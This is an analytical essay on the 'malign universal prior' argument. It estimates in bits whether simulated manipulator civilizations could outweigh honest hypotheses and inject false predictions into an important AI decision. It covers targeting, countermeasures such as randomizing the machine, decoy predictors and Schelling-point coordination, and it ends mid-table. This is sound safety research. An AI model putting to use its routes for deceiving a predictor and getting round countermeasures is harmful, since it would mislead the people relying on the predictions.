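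We can also apply Gibbs' inequality to all the honest hypotheses together, by setting r(x) = 2^(−K) for each target x. These weights add up to at most one because they belong to different programs. On any single target, the manipulators' score is better than the honest one by log2(q(x)/2^(−K)) = K − D = S. The average targeting saving is therefore the divergence of the honest weights from q, which can't be negative.

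This also shows that manipulators gain their advantage as data arrive. Before any data, they have a weight of 2^(−C), and the honest hypotheses for all possible sources may have a combined weight close to 1. The data then eliminate hypotheses on both sides, but the honest side loses K bits, because only one of its hypotheses survives, while the manipulators lose only K − S. Christiano similarly says that the logarithm of the manipulators' weight can only be expected to rise as the predictor conditions on more data. This holds for their share of the prior after conditioning, not for their absolute weight, which never increases.

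A commenter on Xu's post accepted that specifying the Earth takes both sides the same number of bits, but thought that the manipulators' remaining advantage would shrink to nothing as the string got longer, because the data would reveal which language the predictor uses. However, the manipulators keep the bits they gained as the honest hypotheses for predictors with other languages lost their weight. They gain nothing further from having guessed the language once the data have revealed it.

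Gibbs' inequality shows only that S is at least zero on average, but manipulators need S to be larger than C. If C is 60 bits and the average saving S is 20 bits, manipulators are still 40 bits behind on average, even though they have the best possible expected score on the targets they care about.

The average also uses the manipulators' weights, so a predictor they value very little hardly affects it. Suppose the honest hypothesis for some unimportant predictor takes 150 bits and manipulators give that predictor a share of 2^(−200). The saving is then −50 bits, and the honest hypothesis wins by 110 bits. But manipulators can't put much effort into targets like this. If the saving is below −10 bits for every target in a group, q gives each target less than a thousandth of its honest weight. Since the honest weights add up to at most one, the whole group gets less than a thousandth of the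 manipulators' effort.

Manipulators also have to know q. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist points out that beings inside a program can't run the exact universal prior. Manipulators therefore have to estimate how the prior's users will behave. If their estimate is wrong, their average loss rises by the divergence of the estimate from the true q. In the earlier case of two targets, one three times as common as the other, manipulators who get the ratio backwards and divide their effort 1 to 3 lose an average of 1.60 bits to dilution instead of 0.81.

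That loss is trivial, but the relevant q covers whole data sequences, and errors add up along a sequence. An estimate that loses an average of a thousandth of a bit on each bit of a camera feed loses 1,000 bits over a million-bit feed. In the worked example, this would be far more than the manipulators could tolerate. They can correct some errors by hedging between several estimates. Giving a tenth of their effort to each of ten estimates loses them at most 3.3 bits compared with using the best of the ten throughout, but this helps only if one of the ten is good.

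### Xu's megabyte

Xu offers a different reason to think that manipulators can overcome the penalty for their own complexity. When someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, the data will include the information that someone is using the prior, that the decision is important, and which universal machine defines program length. Most programs don't compute universes, many universes have no observers, some observers never come up with the prior, and few decisions are both important and based on it. Xu guesses that all this information amounts to at least a megabyte, but admits to some "cart-horse issues" with the estimate.

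Any program that survives the conditioning must then be at least a megabyte long. Specifying a universe with manipulators takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes by Xu's estimate, so Xu concludes that about a million bytes are left over. Those bytes can specify properties of the universe that make its inhabitants more likely to want to influence this particular decision.

A commenter objected that Xu should compare manipulators with the honest hypothesis, the true explanation of the data, rather than with the raw data. The honest hypothesis specifies our universe and where in it to find the data, and in an orderly universe this should be much shorter than the raw data. Xu replied that the megabyte already refers to the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints them, rather than to their raw length. On that reading, the honest hypothesis is itself at least a megabyte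 long.

Xu's reply puts K at about 8 million bits but doesn't estimate S. The leftover bytes aren't free for manipulators to use, because their program has to match the same data, and singling out those data could take nearly all of those bytes. If the saving were zero, a civilization of 1,000 bytes would make the manipulators lose by 8,000 bits, even though 1,000 bytes is only 0.1% of a megabyte.

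Most of the megabyte, if the figure is right at all, seems more likely to describe the particular circumstances of one predictor, which the honest hypothesis and the manipulators both have to specify. Xu's list of properties suggests instead that the megabyte measures how rare important uses of the prior are. It would then be S, which would settle the matter in the manipulators' favour. But Xu's own figures make this reading hard to believe. They allow at most 1,000 bytes for specifying an inhabited universe, so nearly all of the megabyte would have to come from how rarely the inhabitants use the prior for something important. Even within inhabited universes, the odds against such a use would be 2 to the power of several million.

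Xu also questioned whether it makes sense to treat manipulators as competing with the true explanation, and compared this to making the "exec" version of a python^10 program compete with the ordinary version. But programs do compete under the universal prior, which is why it matters that the "exec" version is shorter.

The commenter suggested two advantages that could let manipulators outweigh the honest hypothesis despite their own complexity. They might find the data easily because the decision is important, or they might favor our universe over others because they value it for its own sake, perhaps for the life in it. Either way, the predictor's data would be on a shorter list for the manipulators than for the honest hypothesis. The commenter thought that if the second advantage were large enough, the argument would amount to a case that we are living in a simulation. Xu answered that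 the argument requires only that someone could simulate our universe, whether or not anyone does.

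## How much do the agents save by aiming only at important predictors and favourable priors?

The odds of manipulators to the honest hypothesis are 2^(S − C) to 1, where S is the number of bits they save by choosing their targets and C is the number of bits it takes to specify the manipulators. They therefore outweigh the honest hypothesis only if S is greater than C. They choose targets through the anthropic update, ignoring predictors whose machine gives the manipulators' universe little weight and decisions the manipulators don't care about.

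### Guesses for the two parts

Suppose a civilization finds that its physics is a very short program for a Turing machine but a long one in most other languages. It should concentrate on predictors who measure program length with Turing machines, because they will give it far more weight than other predictors will. Christiano describes such a civilization in the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, in a story he calls not particularly realistic. The civilization has simulated astronomical numbers of others and knows which models of computation they use to define the prior. Perhaps one in a million uses something equivalent to Turing machines. By ignoring the rest, the civilization can put a million times as much effort into each remaining predictor, which saves 20 bits.

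Xu's guess in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is similar. Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that suits a given group of manipulators, which would save them 20 to 30 bits. Xu adds that "conservatively" one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which would save another 10 bits. If the two fractions are independent, S is 30 to 40 bits. In the comments on a 2018 post by Vlad Mikulik, Christiano used an illustrative guess of one string in a quadrillion, which would make S 50 bits.

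Whether any of these is enough depends on C, the number of bits needed to specify the manipulators. C is no more than 20 to 30 bits based on Christiano's estimate of their initial weight, and 128 bits based on Xu's figure of 16 bytes. The worked example used 60 bits. The table gives S − C for each combination, and manipulators win where it is positive.

| Guess about the targets | S | C = 20 | C = 30 | C = 60 | C = 128 |
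|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important decisions only (1 in 1,000) | 10 bits | −10 | −20 | −50 | −118 |
| Both parts, Xu's lower guess | 30 bits | +10 | 0 | −30 | −98 |
| Both parts, Xu's higher guess | 40 bits | +20 | +10 | −20 | −88 |
| One string in a quadrillion | 50 bits | +30 | +20 | −10 | −78 |

With Christiano's C, manipulators win or tie in every row that includes the saving from favourable machines. With C at 60, they lose in every row, though by only 10 bits in the last one. All these inputs are guesses, and the guesses for C differ by more than the guesses for S.

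Xu concludes that manipulators quite likely control a non-trivial fraction of the prior in an important decision. That doesn't follow from Xu's own figures, which leave the manipulators about 90 bits short. But those figures cover only the fraction of universes with a suitable machine and the fraction of decisions that matter, and most of the places a program could read data from are not decisions at all. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre by its position takes about 268 bits. Manipulators who ignore empty space might save many of those bits, which could make up the shortfall even with C at 128. How many they save depends on how many important predictors there are, and on whether a program could specify such places in fewer bits than their coordinates take.

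Another problem is that Xu's C assumes the language in which the Game of Life has the shortest description. Assuming a favourable language doesn't count the same saving twice, because a favourable machine lowers C for the predictor who uses it, while the rarity of such machines raises S. But a particular predictor has only one machine, and its C depends on the inhabited universe with the shortest description in that machine's language. Xu instead took one universe and looked for the language that suits it best. An ordinary language might or might not have another inhabited universe that is as short as the Game of Life is in Xu's.

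### How different do the machines have to be?

Manipulators gain by ignoring a predictor only if its machine gives them much less weight. If a 5-bit interpreter is enough to translate from the favourable language to the predictor's, the predictor gives the manipulators' universe at least 1/32 of the weight that the favourable machine would. If such predictors were a thousand times as common as predictors with the favourable machine, manipulators who ignored them would give up most of their influence. The guess of one in a million assumes that translating between machines usually takes a much longer interpreter.

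More data does little to reduce the effect of the choice of machine, because manipulators copy the honest hypothesis until the moment they want to deceive. If one machine favours them by 20 bits more than another does, that 20-bit advantage will remain after a million bits of accurate prediction. This is true even for the exact prior, although Neth describes the standard result that different versions of it converge as they see more data. Neth also argues that computable approximations don't always converge.

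In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist raises a difficulty that applies especially to favourable priors. A predictor whose prior favours the manipulators' universe runs the program for that universe. If the manipulators simulate this predictor, their simulation eventually contains copies of themselves, who run another simulation, and so on. Each copy runs much more slowly than the one outside it, because the simulation also has to compute irrelevant galaxies and the predictor's other programs. By the time the manipulators' simulation reaches the point where the predictor reads their output, they would already have produced that output in their distant past.

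nostalgebraist allows that they might infer what happens later without simulating it. They could guess that a channel the predictor has used once will be used again. It would be much harder to work out what they want to output, because they would have to forecast another world over an extremely long time. The loop seems less of a problem for choosing targets. Manipulators could recognize which machine a predictor has adopted from its design, before it runs any programs. They would save the same 20 or 30 bits, but might use the influence badly.

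### Are important things simple anyway?

Manipulators save bits by aiming at important targets only if importance varies among targets that are equally hard to specify. One commenter on Mikulik's post doubted that it does. The commenter argued that if predicting a string is commonly useful, there should be a simple reason why, and this reason should offer a way to compute the string without any agents. A process that takes many bits to specify occurs correspondingly rarely, so predicting it is less useful.

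If this were right, a target's importance would be roughly proportional to the weight of its honest hypothesis. Manipulators who aimed at important strings would then divide their effort just as the universal prior divides its weight, and S would be close to zero.

Christiano disagreed. He argued that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler. He thought this difference in importance alone gave anyone who weights targets by importance an advantage of about the logarithm of a quadrillion.

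The Earth's volume is about 10^21 cubic metres, so it takes about 70 bits to pick out one of them. If a million of those cubic metres contain a camera that matters, choosing among them takes 20 bits, and manipulators save the other 50. That happens to match Christiano's figure. They would save 40 bits if there were a billion such cameras, and all 70 if there were only one.

The participant seems to confuse how often people find a prediction useful with how much depends on it. Rare processes are less useful to predict on the whole, but manipulators don't need their targets to be common. One camera feed in one building could matter more to them than a whole planet's weather. The objection is still partly right, because importance and simplicity may be correlated. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth allows that an inhabited planet may take fewer bits to specify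 than an arbitrary one. If inhabited planets took 10 fewer bits to specify, manipulators would save 10 fewer bits by looking only at those. The correlation would have to be nearly perfect to remove the saving, and the camera example is a good reason to think it isn't.

The participant's other claim, that whatever makes a string important also gives a short way to specify it, does not depend on this correlation. Christiano answered that the "entire game" is in the constants, and that the question is how many bits it takes to specify that people's predictions of a string, made with the universal prior, are very important. He thought this would probably take more bits than specifying some feature of a rich universe that life can control, but allowed that it might not.

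S is also probably smaller than the length of the honest hypothesis. In a January 2020 post listed in the index *Malign Prior Arguments*, the forum writer interstice thought that the laws of physics probably take only a few hundred bits to specify, while our experiences probably take more than 10,000. Some of the additional bits specify a set of Everett branches, the separate histories into which quantum events divide the world on one interpretation of physics. Manipulators can skip the histories in which nobody makes an important prediction. But most of the bits that distinguish one history from another probably record accidents with no bearing on importance, and manipulators have to match those accidents just as the honest hypothesis does.

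### The lexical update

interstice calls the two parts of the anthropic update the "importance update" and the "lexical update". The lexical update is the saving from knowing the predictor's machine. interstice's post accepted the importance update but argued that the lexical one cancels out.

Christiano considers a case where our universe is simple in language U, but we define our prior with a different language, V. He argues that the manipulators with a lot of weight in our prior live in universes that are simple in V. They can tell this from their own physics, so they know to look for predictors who use V, and they gain an advantage over any program that has to specify V.

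interstice's objection concerned what such manipulators would want. Those in universes that are simple in U had been supposed to care about other universes that are simple in U. By the same reasoning, manipulators in universes that are simple in V should care about universes that are simple in V, and ours isn't one of them. The harder it is to describe U in V, the less they care about us, and the more bits it takes to find manipulators who bother with us. interstice thought that this loss would on average equal the gain.

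Christiano answered, tentatively, that the honest hypothesis suffers the same loss. We use V to define our prior, so our own universe is complicated in the language that determines the honest hypothesis's weight. The honest hypothesis only gives a location and doesn't mention importance or machines, but we can divide its weight into four factors:

- the weight of our world in V
- the chance that a place in our world is where someone makes an important prediction
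- the chance that someone making an important prediction uses V
- the chance of picking us from everyone who does

The share of effort that the manipulators spend on us contains only the first and last factors. It omits the two middle factors, which are the anthropic update. The manipulators care about our world in proportion to its weight in V, and once they have chosen it, they target the people who use V directly. The penalty interstice pointed out is in the first factor, which is the same on both sides.

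For example, suppose the four factors take 80, 10, 20 and 40 bits. The honest hypothesis takes all 150, and the manipulators lose 120 to dilution, so S is 30 bits. If our world were 50 bits more complicated in V, the honest hypothesis would take 200 bits and the manipulators would lose 170, so S would still be 30.

interstice accepted this and restated it for a stronger rival. Imagine a short program that takes two languages and lists every place where someone uses the second to define a universal prior, weighted by how much those places affect worlds that are simple in the first. To find us, it needs descriptions of both U and V, written in V. The manipulators also have to pay for U, because only some of them will care about worlds that are simple in U. But they don't have to pay for V, since they already live in a universe that V favours. Even against this rival, the lexical update saves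 as many bits as it takes to describe V in its own language.

The number of bits a program needs to refer to its own language might be small. A language with a command like Python's "exec" already contains an interpreter for itself, so a few bits could be enough. A very simple machine has no such command, so the program would have to build an interpreter. None of this affects the comparison with the honest hypothesis, because the saving there depends on how rare V is among people making important predictions.

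### Choosing the machine at random

If manipulators gain by knowing the predictor's universal machine, the predictor could try to hide it. Xu discusses making the choice of machine depend on very precise historical data. Manipulators would then need a lot of computation to find out which prior the predictor uses, because they would have to simulate that history exactly. No civilization could count on being favoured, and Xu says one might hope that they would all stop caring about the decision.

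In general, a predictor that draws its machine at random from R very different ones lowers S by log2 R bits. Suppose that, averaged over all predictors, the chance of using a machine that suits some group of manipulators is one in a million. A predictor that is certain to use that machine is worth a million times the average to them, which saves them 20 bits. If the predictor instead draws from a million machines, it has a one in a million chance of using theirs, so it is worth no more than the average and the saving disappears. If it draws from a trillion machines, it is worth a millionth of the average. The machine part of S is then −20 bits, because the manipulators would rather spend their effort on predictors that don't randomize.

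Randomizing the choice of machine doesn't remove the saving from importance, because manipulators can still recognize that a decision matters and ignore the insides of stars. On Xu's figures, drawing from as many machines as are in use reduces S from 30–40 bits to 10. With C at 20, manipulators would then lose by 10 bits instead of winning by 10 to 20. But if S is 50 bits because important cameras are rare among places on Earth, none of that saving comes from the machine, and only a draw from more machines than predictors ordinarily use would reduce it.

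The candidate machines also have to be very different from one another. If short interpreters can translate between them, a universe that is simple on one will be fairly simple on all of them, and its inhabitants won't need to know which one the predictor drew. But a predictor that draws a strange machine may take longer to learn, because the limit on the prior's total prediction error grows with the length of the honest hypothesis, which may be longer on that machine.

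Xu gives two reasons why the countermeasure might fail. First, simulating precise histories may not be difficult in every universe. If one group of manipulators in a thousand, by weight, has enough computing power to do it, then counting only those groups adds 10 bits to C, but they recover the full 20 or 30 bits of the machine part. The predictor has then gained 10 bits of protection against them. Second, the manipulators don't need to know which history is the real one. Each simulated history comes with its own choice of machine, so they can aim at the histories in which the choice favours them.

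Alternatively, civilizations might coordinate without communicating. Suppose each of the million machines favours some civilization. Acting alone, each civilization would put a millionth of its normal effort into this predictor. If they could all agree to put in the full amount, any machine the predictor drew would favour a civilization that had made that effort, and the predictor would lose the benefit of randomizing. The agreement would have to commit whichever civilization ends up with influence to using it partly on behalf of the others.

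### Predictors that nobody would target

The saving from importance is positive only for predictors that matter more than average to manipulators, and it varies widely among those. An extreme case is a proposal Xu describes as a "hail mary", in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct the goals that will control its entire future. A decision a million times as valuable to manipulators as the typical important one would get a million times the effort, which would add another 20 bits to S.

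Uses like the random number generator are at the other extreme, as is a program that compresses photographs, another example from the comments on Xu's post. Suppose such a predictor uses a machine that saves manipulators 20 bits, but matters to them a millionth as much as the average data source. The two parts cancel, so S is zero and the honest hypothesis wins by C bits. The dilution objection seems to succeed for predictors like these. However, the manipulators decide what is important, so a predictor isn't safe just because its user finds the question unimportant.

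A predictor isn't safer just because few others use the universal prior. Xu imagines every civilization becoming so worried about manipulation that none relies on the prior, so there would be nothing to gain by influencing it. Xu expects this not to hold if some civilizations don't notice the danger, for instance in a universe with so much computing power that people start using a close approximation as soon as they discover the prior. Each civilization that kept using the prior would then attract more of the manipulators' effort. If half of the targets disappear, each remaining target gets twice the share, or one more bit. C would also rise if fewer civilizations attempted manipulation because targets were scarce, and it is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

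Even an unimportant predictor might attract agents who simply like predicting things. Xu points out that they could concentrate on favourable machines just as manipulators do, and might outperform other programs in the long run. Their C would include the bits needed to find agents with this taste. If one civilization in a million had it, that would take 20 bits, which by Xu's lower guess is about as many as they would save by choosing favourable machines. Xu isn't sure that their influence would be harmful. They might want to make our universe more predictable, but Xu warns that guesses about the preferences of simulated agents are likely to be wrong.

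## Could a program without agents pick out the same important predictions?

In the later exchange with Christiano, Cohen proposed another rival to the manipulators besides the honest hypothesis. This was a short program that makes the anthropic update directly, with no agents in it. It draws other programs at random from the universal prior, keeps the ones that compute a world where someone bases an important decision on a prediction, and prints the data that this decision-maker receives. The program would concentrate on important targets just as manipulators do, but with no agents trying to influence the decision, it would keep printing accurate bits when the crucial decision came.

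If this program had much more weight than the manipulators, the manipulators would lose even where they beat the honest hypothesis. Christiano considered such rivals in 2016 and thought there was little room for them, because if manipulators take only a few tens of bits to specify, a rival has to be at least that simple and also make the anthropic update. interstice also thought that a short program could compete only if it had access to q, the distribution of data across important uses of the prior, and that q would be very hard to specify briefly.

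### Why dilution drops out

Let A be the length of Cohen's direct program in bits. Suppose it divides its weight among targets according to the same q that the manipulators use. Its weight on target x is then

2^(−A) × q(x)

The manipulators' weight on x is 2^(−C) × q(x), so the odds of malign to direct are

2^(A − C)

The share q(x) cancels, and so does the dilution penalty. Manipulators outweigh the direct program only if C is less than A, whether there are a hundred targets or 2^900.

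In the worked example, manipulators with a dilution cost of 50 bits beat the honest hypothesis by 40 bits. A direct program of 30 bits, compared with the manipulators' 60, would beat them by 30 bits, or about a billion to one. If the dilution cost were 130 bits, the direct program would need 160 bits in total and lose to the honest hypothesis, which takes 150. The manipulators would still be 30 bits behind the direct program. Manipulators therefore need C to be smaller than both S and A to dominate a prediction.

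All this assumes that both sides use the same q. Manipulators might do better by using what they know about their own world. Cohen considered this and thought the gain would cancel out. Manipulators in a world like ours could concentrate on worlds like ours, but specifying that they live in such a world takes extra bits.

Wei Dai had raised a harder case in 2019, in a discussion of an AI design by Cohen that used a prior with a penalty for slow programs. Wei Dai argued that aliens would look for worlds that they could take over through their output and that were worth taking over, rather than imitate important predictors in general. Cohen conceded that a distribution with these two filters might take more bits to describe directly than to reach through the aliens. The direct program could leave the filters out, but it would then be at a disadvantage on the vulnerable predictors. If one important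 predictor in a thousand is vulnerable, manipulators can put a thousand times more effort into each vulnerable one than if they spread their effort over all important predictors, which gives them an advantage of about 10 bits over the direct program.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen then estimated a numerical range for each program, and thought there was a 50% chance that an hour of thinking and writing alone would lead to a figure within that range.

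| What has to be specified | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 bits | 10 to 50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 bits | 10 to 30 |
| The agents make good guesses about an output they can control | 40 bits, later 25 | 18 to 150, later 15 to 60 |
| They decide to output the anthropically updated prior | 15 bits | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to make a false prediction | 5 bits | 1 to 12 |
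| **Manipulators in total (C)** | 96 bits, later 81 | |
| **Direct program (A)** | 30 bits | 18 to 100 |

The table includes the second row because a program that starts printing before anyone evolves has already printed bits that nobody chose, and these are very unlikely to match a target. The third row covers whether manipulators can find and control a channel, which is a separate dispute. Cohen lowered the figure in that row after Christiano asked whether it meant the simplest channel that an advanced civilization could control with modest resources.

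On the best guesses, the direct program wins by 66 bits, or by 51 after the revision. Even 51 bits means odds of about two quadrillion to one. But the ranges also allow manipulators to win. If the direct program took 100 bits, they would win by 4 bits on Cohen's original guess for C and by 19 on the revised one. Cohen also said that the ranges were fairly correlated, so several of the guesses could easily be wrong in the same direction.

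Cohen didn't know how many bits it takes to get past trivial programs, such as one that prints only zeros. This unknown number has to be added to both the first row and the direct program, so it doesn't affect how they compare with each other. It would count against both in a comparison with the honest hypothesis.

If C is 81 or 96 bits, the direct program may not be needed, because manipulators would lose to the honest hypothesis under any of the guesses for the targeting saving, S, which ran from 30 to 50 bits. The direct program matters most if manipulators need as few bits as Christiano believes. With his 20 to 30 bits for C and Cohen's 30 for A, manipulators would tie with the direct program or beat it by up to 10 bits.

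The two decisions in the table add up to 20 bits, so about one civilization in a million attempts manipulation. Christiano found this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". He also didn't see why Cohen separated the two decisions, since a civilization that works to match predictors' data presumably does it to influence them. Cohen had in mind civilizations that believe they will stop existing if they output a wrong bit. The 5 bits mean that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to control their output are only trying to survive.

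Christiano thought such a belief would be a metaphysical mistake. If it is still common, the civilizations that try to survive would match the same data and then keep predicting accurately, with 31 times the weight of the manipulators. That alone would limit the manipulators to about 3% of the probability, even without an agentless program.

### Is importance a short concept?

Cohen's 30 bits for the direct program is the least supported number in the table. When Christiano asked for a candidate, Cohen didn't know how to encode one but presumed that a fairly simple encoding exists, because the concept was simple enough for Christiano to describe. But Christiano described it in English to readers who already know what a decision is. A program for a bare Turing machine would have to define decisions, importance and the use of a prior in terms of marks on a tape.

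Christiano's main objection was that the direct program has to include a specification of the universal prior. He argued that in a simple model of computation, even a simple interpreter for that model is far more complicated than the simplest universes one can write in it. Manipulators don't have this problem, because they can work out the prior after they evolve.

Cohen replied that the manipulators face the same overhead. Advanced agents can live only in universes that have the machinery for universal computation, so worlds that organize themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as worlds that organize themselves into life. Cohen thought the updated prior is one of those simple computations.

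This reply seems to show less than Cohen needs. A universe that can support any computation won't necessarily carry out a particular one. In the Game of Life, someone can build a computer out of cells, but the starting pattern has to contain both the computer and its program. Manipulators also need a particular computation, but they search for it themselves, which adds no bits beyond those needed to specify that they exist and decide to look. Cohen's argument would work if the updated prior were simple enough to arise often without anyone looking for it, but it's hard to see why it would be.

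Wei Dai gave an analogy for this in the 2019 discussion. Suppose a robot is stranded on a planet with no technology, and we want the shortest program that will eventually get it to another star. The robot would have to solve a huge number of problems on the way. A list of all the solutions could easily be longer than the code for a general intelligence that has some reason to travel and finds the solutions itself. Similarly, specifying agents who want to predict us might take fewer bits than specifying a good method of predicting us.

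Cohen thought the methods such agents discover would probably be elegant, so a program could contain the method without the agents. Christiano saw no reason why the anthropic update, the weighting by importance or the update on the choice of prior should be simpler than the simplest physics that produces life. Cohen accepted that their intuitions differed and was unwilling to rely on his own.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth lists the evolution of intelligent life in Adversaria as a requirement of the malign argument. Manipulators that evolve can recognize important decisions without anyone having to define them. If a program instead had a definition of intelligence written into it, pointing straight at the predictor would be simpler than going through Adversaria. So Cohen's program gets more weight in the prior than the manipulators do if that definition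 takes fewer bits than specifying a universe where intelligence evolves and then turns to manipulation.

### Searching for what agents could make

Christiano also thought Cohen had compared the wrong programs. The direct program searches many possible worlds for important predictions, but a malign hypothesis could search many worlds too. Christiano therefore proposed replacing the first three rows of the table with the simplest program that looks for some pattern agents could make on purpose. Such a program might print the sequence that appears most often in a world, or whatever that world's highest-energy experiments spell out. Manipulators would guess that such programs exist and write their message where the programs look.

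Both programs then need the same machinery for running worlds and searching them, so those bits cancel, leaving only the bits needed to describe what to look for. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the easiest pattern for agents to make takes fewer bits to describe than "an important prediction". For any version of Cohen's program, Christiano could think of an obviously simpler one that a sophisticated civilization could exploit. He added that if the search looked for something that hardly ever occurs unless someone is trying to send a message, it could largely avoid the 15 bits for the decision to output the updated prior.

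Cohen agreed that this would save a lot compared with the first three rows, but saw much less difference between the two searches. Important worlds are probably the ones with agents in them, so looking for important predictions is similar to looking for agents' messages. Manipulators also don't know which pattern the message-searching program looks for, so they would make many patterns. The program would then need extra steps to combine them or choose among them, and to turn a physical object into a string of bits.

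Cohen also warned against assuming that a broader category is easier to describe. Every prime number has fewer than six factors, yet "prime" is probably simpler to search for. This is true, but Christiano needs only one easily described pattern that agents could make, not a short description of everything they could make.

Cohen's "very preliminary" estimate put the two searches within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Neither of them calculated a total from this. Using the earlier figures, if the direct program takes 30 bits and the search for agents' messages takes 8 to 15 fewer, that search takes 15 to 22.

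| How C is calculated | C | Result against A = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's original table | 96 bits | Direct program wins by 66 bits |
| With the third row revised | 81 bits | Direct program wins by 51 bits |
| Search for messages, plus 20 bits for both decisions | 35 to 42 bits | Direct program wins by 5 to 12 bits |
| Search for messages, plus 5 bits for the false prediction only | 20 to 27 bits | Manipulators win by 3 to 10 bits |

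Christiano's change to the comparison removes most of the direct program's lead, and how much remains depends on whether those 15 bits count. A narrow lead may not stop the manipulators. A lead of 5 bits leaves them with about 3% of the probability, and in 2019 Cohen bet that a team of them with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the probability could take over our world.

The two had agreed on what to compare but still disagreed about the size of the difference. Christiano had called the quantitative question "a blow-out" in the manipulators' favour, while Cohen thought that factors of a thousand or a billion in the manipulators' motives could decide it. Neither wrote out a program for either search. A draft in a very simple language would at least put an upper limit on A, because one can count the bits in a program without running it.

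### Decoys

The direct program contains no manipulators, but it reads its data from worlds that may contain some. Agents in those worlds could create an important prediction artificially. They could build a predictor, feed it the data they expect us to see, give it a decision that looks important, and then show it something false.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes this danger for a version of Solomonoff induction that makes the anthropic update itself, which the ordinary version cannot do. Aliens could fill planets with copies of our situation and interfere at the crucial moment. Weighting each predictor by its influence on the universe might help, since a copy in an alien zoo controls very little. But someone has to decide in advance which parts of the universe matter. If the measure of importance is wrong, aliens can exploit the error, for example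 by giving their copies control of a worthless region that the measure counts as valuable. The post expresses pessimism about getting the measure right before one can do induction.

A very short program would probably have to use a crude measure of importance, which makes the problem worse for Cohen's proposal. If decoys receive a thousandth of the direct program's weight on our data, the manipulators have at least that much weight. The direct program then can't lead them by more than about 10 bits, however many bits it takes to specify manipulators in other ways.

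A commenter on the same post suggests letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code using almost no extra bits. A hypothesis of the form "find the place where this code is running" would then be short. Unlike Cohen's program, it would search for one particular predictor, so it wouldn't have to share its weight with all the other important ones. It would still find any decoys that run the same code. The commenter hoped only to bring the correct hypothesis into the same range of probability as the malign ones, and proposed handling the remaining uncertainty separately.

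## Can the agents guess where they will be read, without any communication?

The largest item in Cohen's estimate of the manipulator cost was for making good guesses about an output the manipulators can control, originally 40 bits and later 25. A malign hypothesis prints whatever its reading rule picks up from the universe it computes, and nobody tells the inhabitants what the rule is. They also have to guess which universal machines the builders of predictors use. Their best hope in both cases is that some options are much more obvious than others.

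### Focal points

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people who can't communicate pick because each expects the others to find it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling presented the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), along with some informal experiments. In one, he asked 42 people to name heads or tails and told them they would win a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Thirty-six chose heads. Two people drawn at random from the 42 would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

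Schelling also asked people to write down any positive number, and 40% wrote 1. Someone who guessed 1 would therefore lose only 1.3 bits, even though there are infinitely many possible answers.

Different people find different answers obvious. Abitbol (2010) asked 199 people from 45 countries similar questions in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*. Only 69% chose heads, and only 8% wrote 1, which came behind 7 and 2. Guessing 1 would have lost 3.6 bits with this group. Schelling's most famous question was where to meet a stranger in New York City, and most people answered Grand Central Station. Many of them were Yale students in the 1950s, who took the train there to meet their dates. Schelling said in *Thomas Schelling*, an interview with Steelman (2005), that later students almost never give that answer.

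The same interview contains a case that is closer to the manipulators' position. Schelling and two friends lost each other in San Antonio while driving across the country, and decided that they needed a plan for the next time. Each spent the afternoon working out alone where to meet in an unfamiliar city. The place had to exist in every city, each city could have only one, any police officer had to know the way, and public transport had to go there. That left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three friends chose the post office, because they had been collecting their mail at post offices during the trip. The general criteria narrowed a whole city to three places, but the friends needed a shared experience to supply the remaining 1.6 bits of information and settle on one.

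### Where a short program would look

The universal prior contains a program for every rule for reading an output channel, and the short rules get the most weight. Once manipulators have settled on a universal machine, they can rank the rules by length and concentrate on the shortest ones they can control. They don't have to guess which channel someone would find obvious, because nobody chooses it. For example, in a grid of cells that starts with a single live cell, Christiano expects a rule that reads that cell to be among the simplest. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that printing a cell's state directly is simpler than printing its opposite.

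The universal machine is different because someone chose it. Builders of predictors will tend to pick machines that are simple and familiar to them, and manipulators can study those habits by simulating many civilizations. This is also how manipulators save bits by favouring certain machines. They would also need to learn how builders encode sensor readings as bits, since a camera feed in the wrong format would not match the predictor's data.

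Manipulators can write on many channels at once. Christiano imagines them producing the highest-energy collisions in their universe, arranging star-sized lumps of matter, building a quadrillion cameras, and making one message the most common pattern anywhere. The channels' weights add. If the manipulators control three channels whose rules take 20, 21 and 22 bits, the combined weight is 1.75 times that of the first alone, which is equivalent to shortening the first rule by 0.8 bits. A thousand 30-bit channels together have about the same weight as one 20-bit channel. When two channels conflict because one needs a region full and the other needs it empty, the manipulators can choose between them at random in proportion to their weights.

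The simplest channels are probably out of reach. A rule that reads one cell from the first moment will have produced a lot of output before anyone evolves. Other rules might read a cell at every tick of the clock, possibly faster than any machine could change it. Manipulators could finish their calculations and then broadcast the results quickly, but the laws of physics might still prevent them from fully controlling the channel. Distance may also put a channel beyond their influence, since most places in our own universe are too far away for us ever to affect.

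A program could skip the early part by starting at a late time, and some very late times have short descriptions. For example, 2^(2^(2^(2^2))) has almost 20,000 digits. But a typical number of that size has no description shorter than its digits. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists as an obstacle for manipulators that pointers to very late times may be too complicated, a point it credits to the researcher Abram Demski. Manipulators can get around this only if they are still in control when one of the few easily described times arrives. A civilization in an endless universe could wait for such a time, but one whose stars burn out might not last that long.

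### Marking the start

A program can wait for a signal instead of specifying a time. Suppose it reads a channel and prints nothing until a particular code of k bits appears, then prints everything that follows. If the bits before the signal look random, each position has a 2^(−k) chance of beginning a match, so after N bits the code will have appeared by chance about N × 2^(−k) times. To keep the chance of a false start below one in a thousand, k has to be about log2 N + 10.

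| What the channel carries before the code | log2 N | Length of code needed |
|---|---|---|
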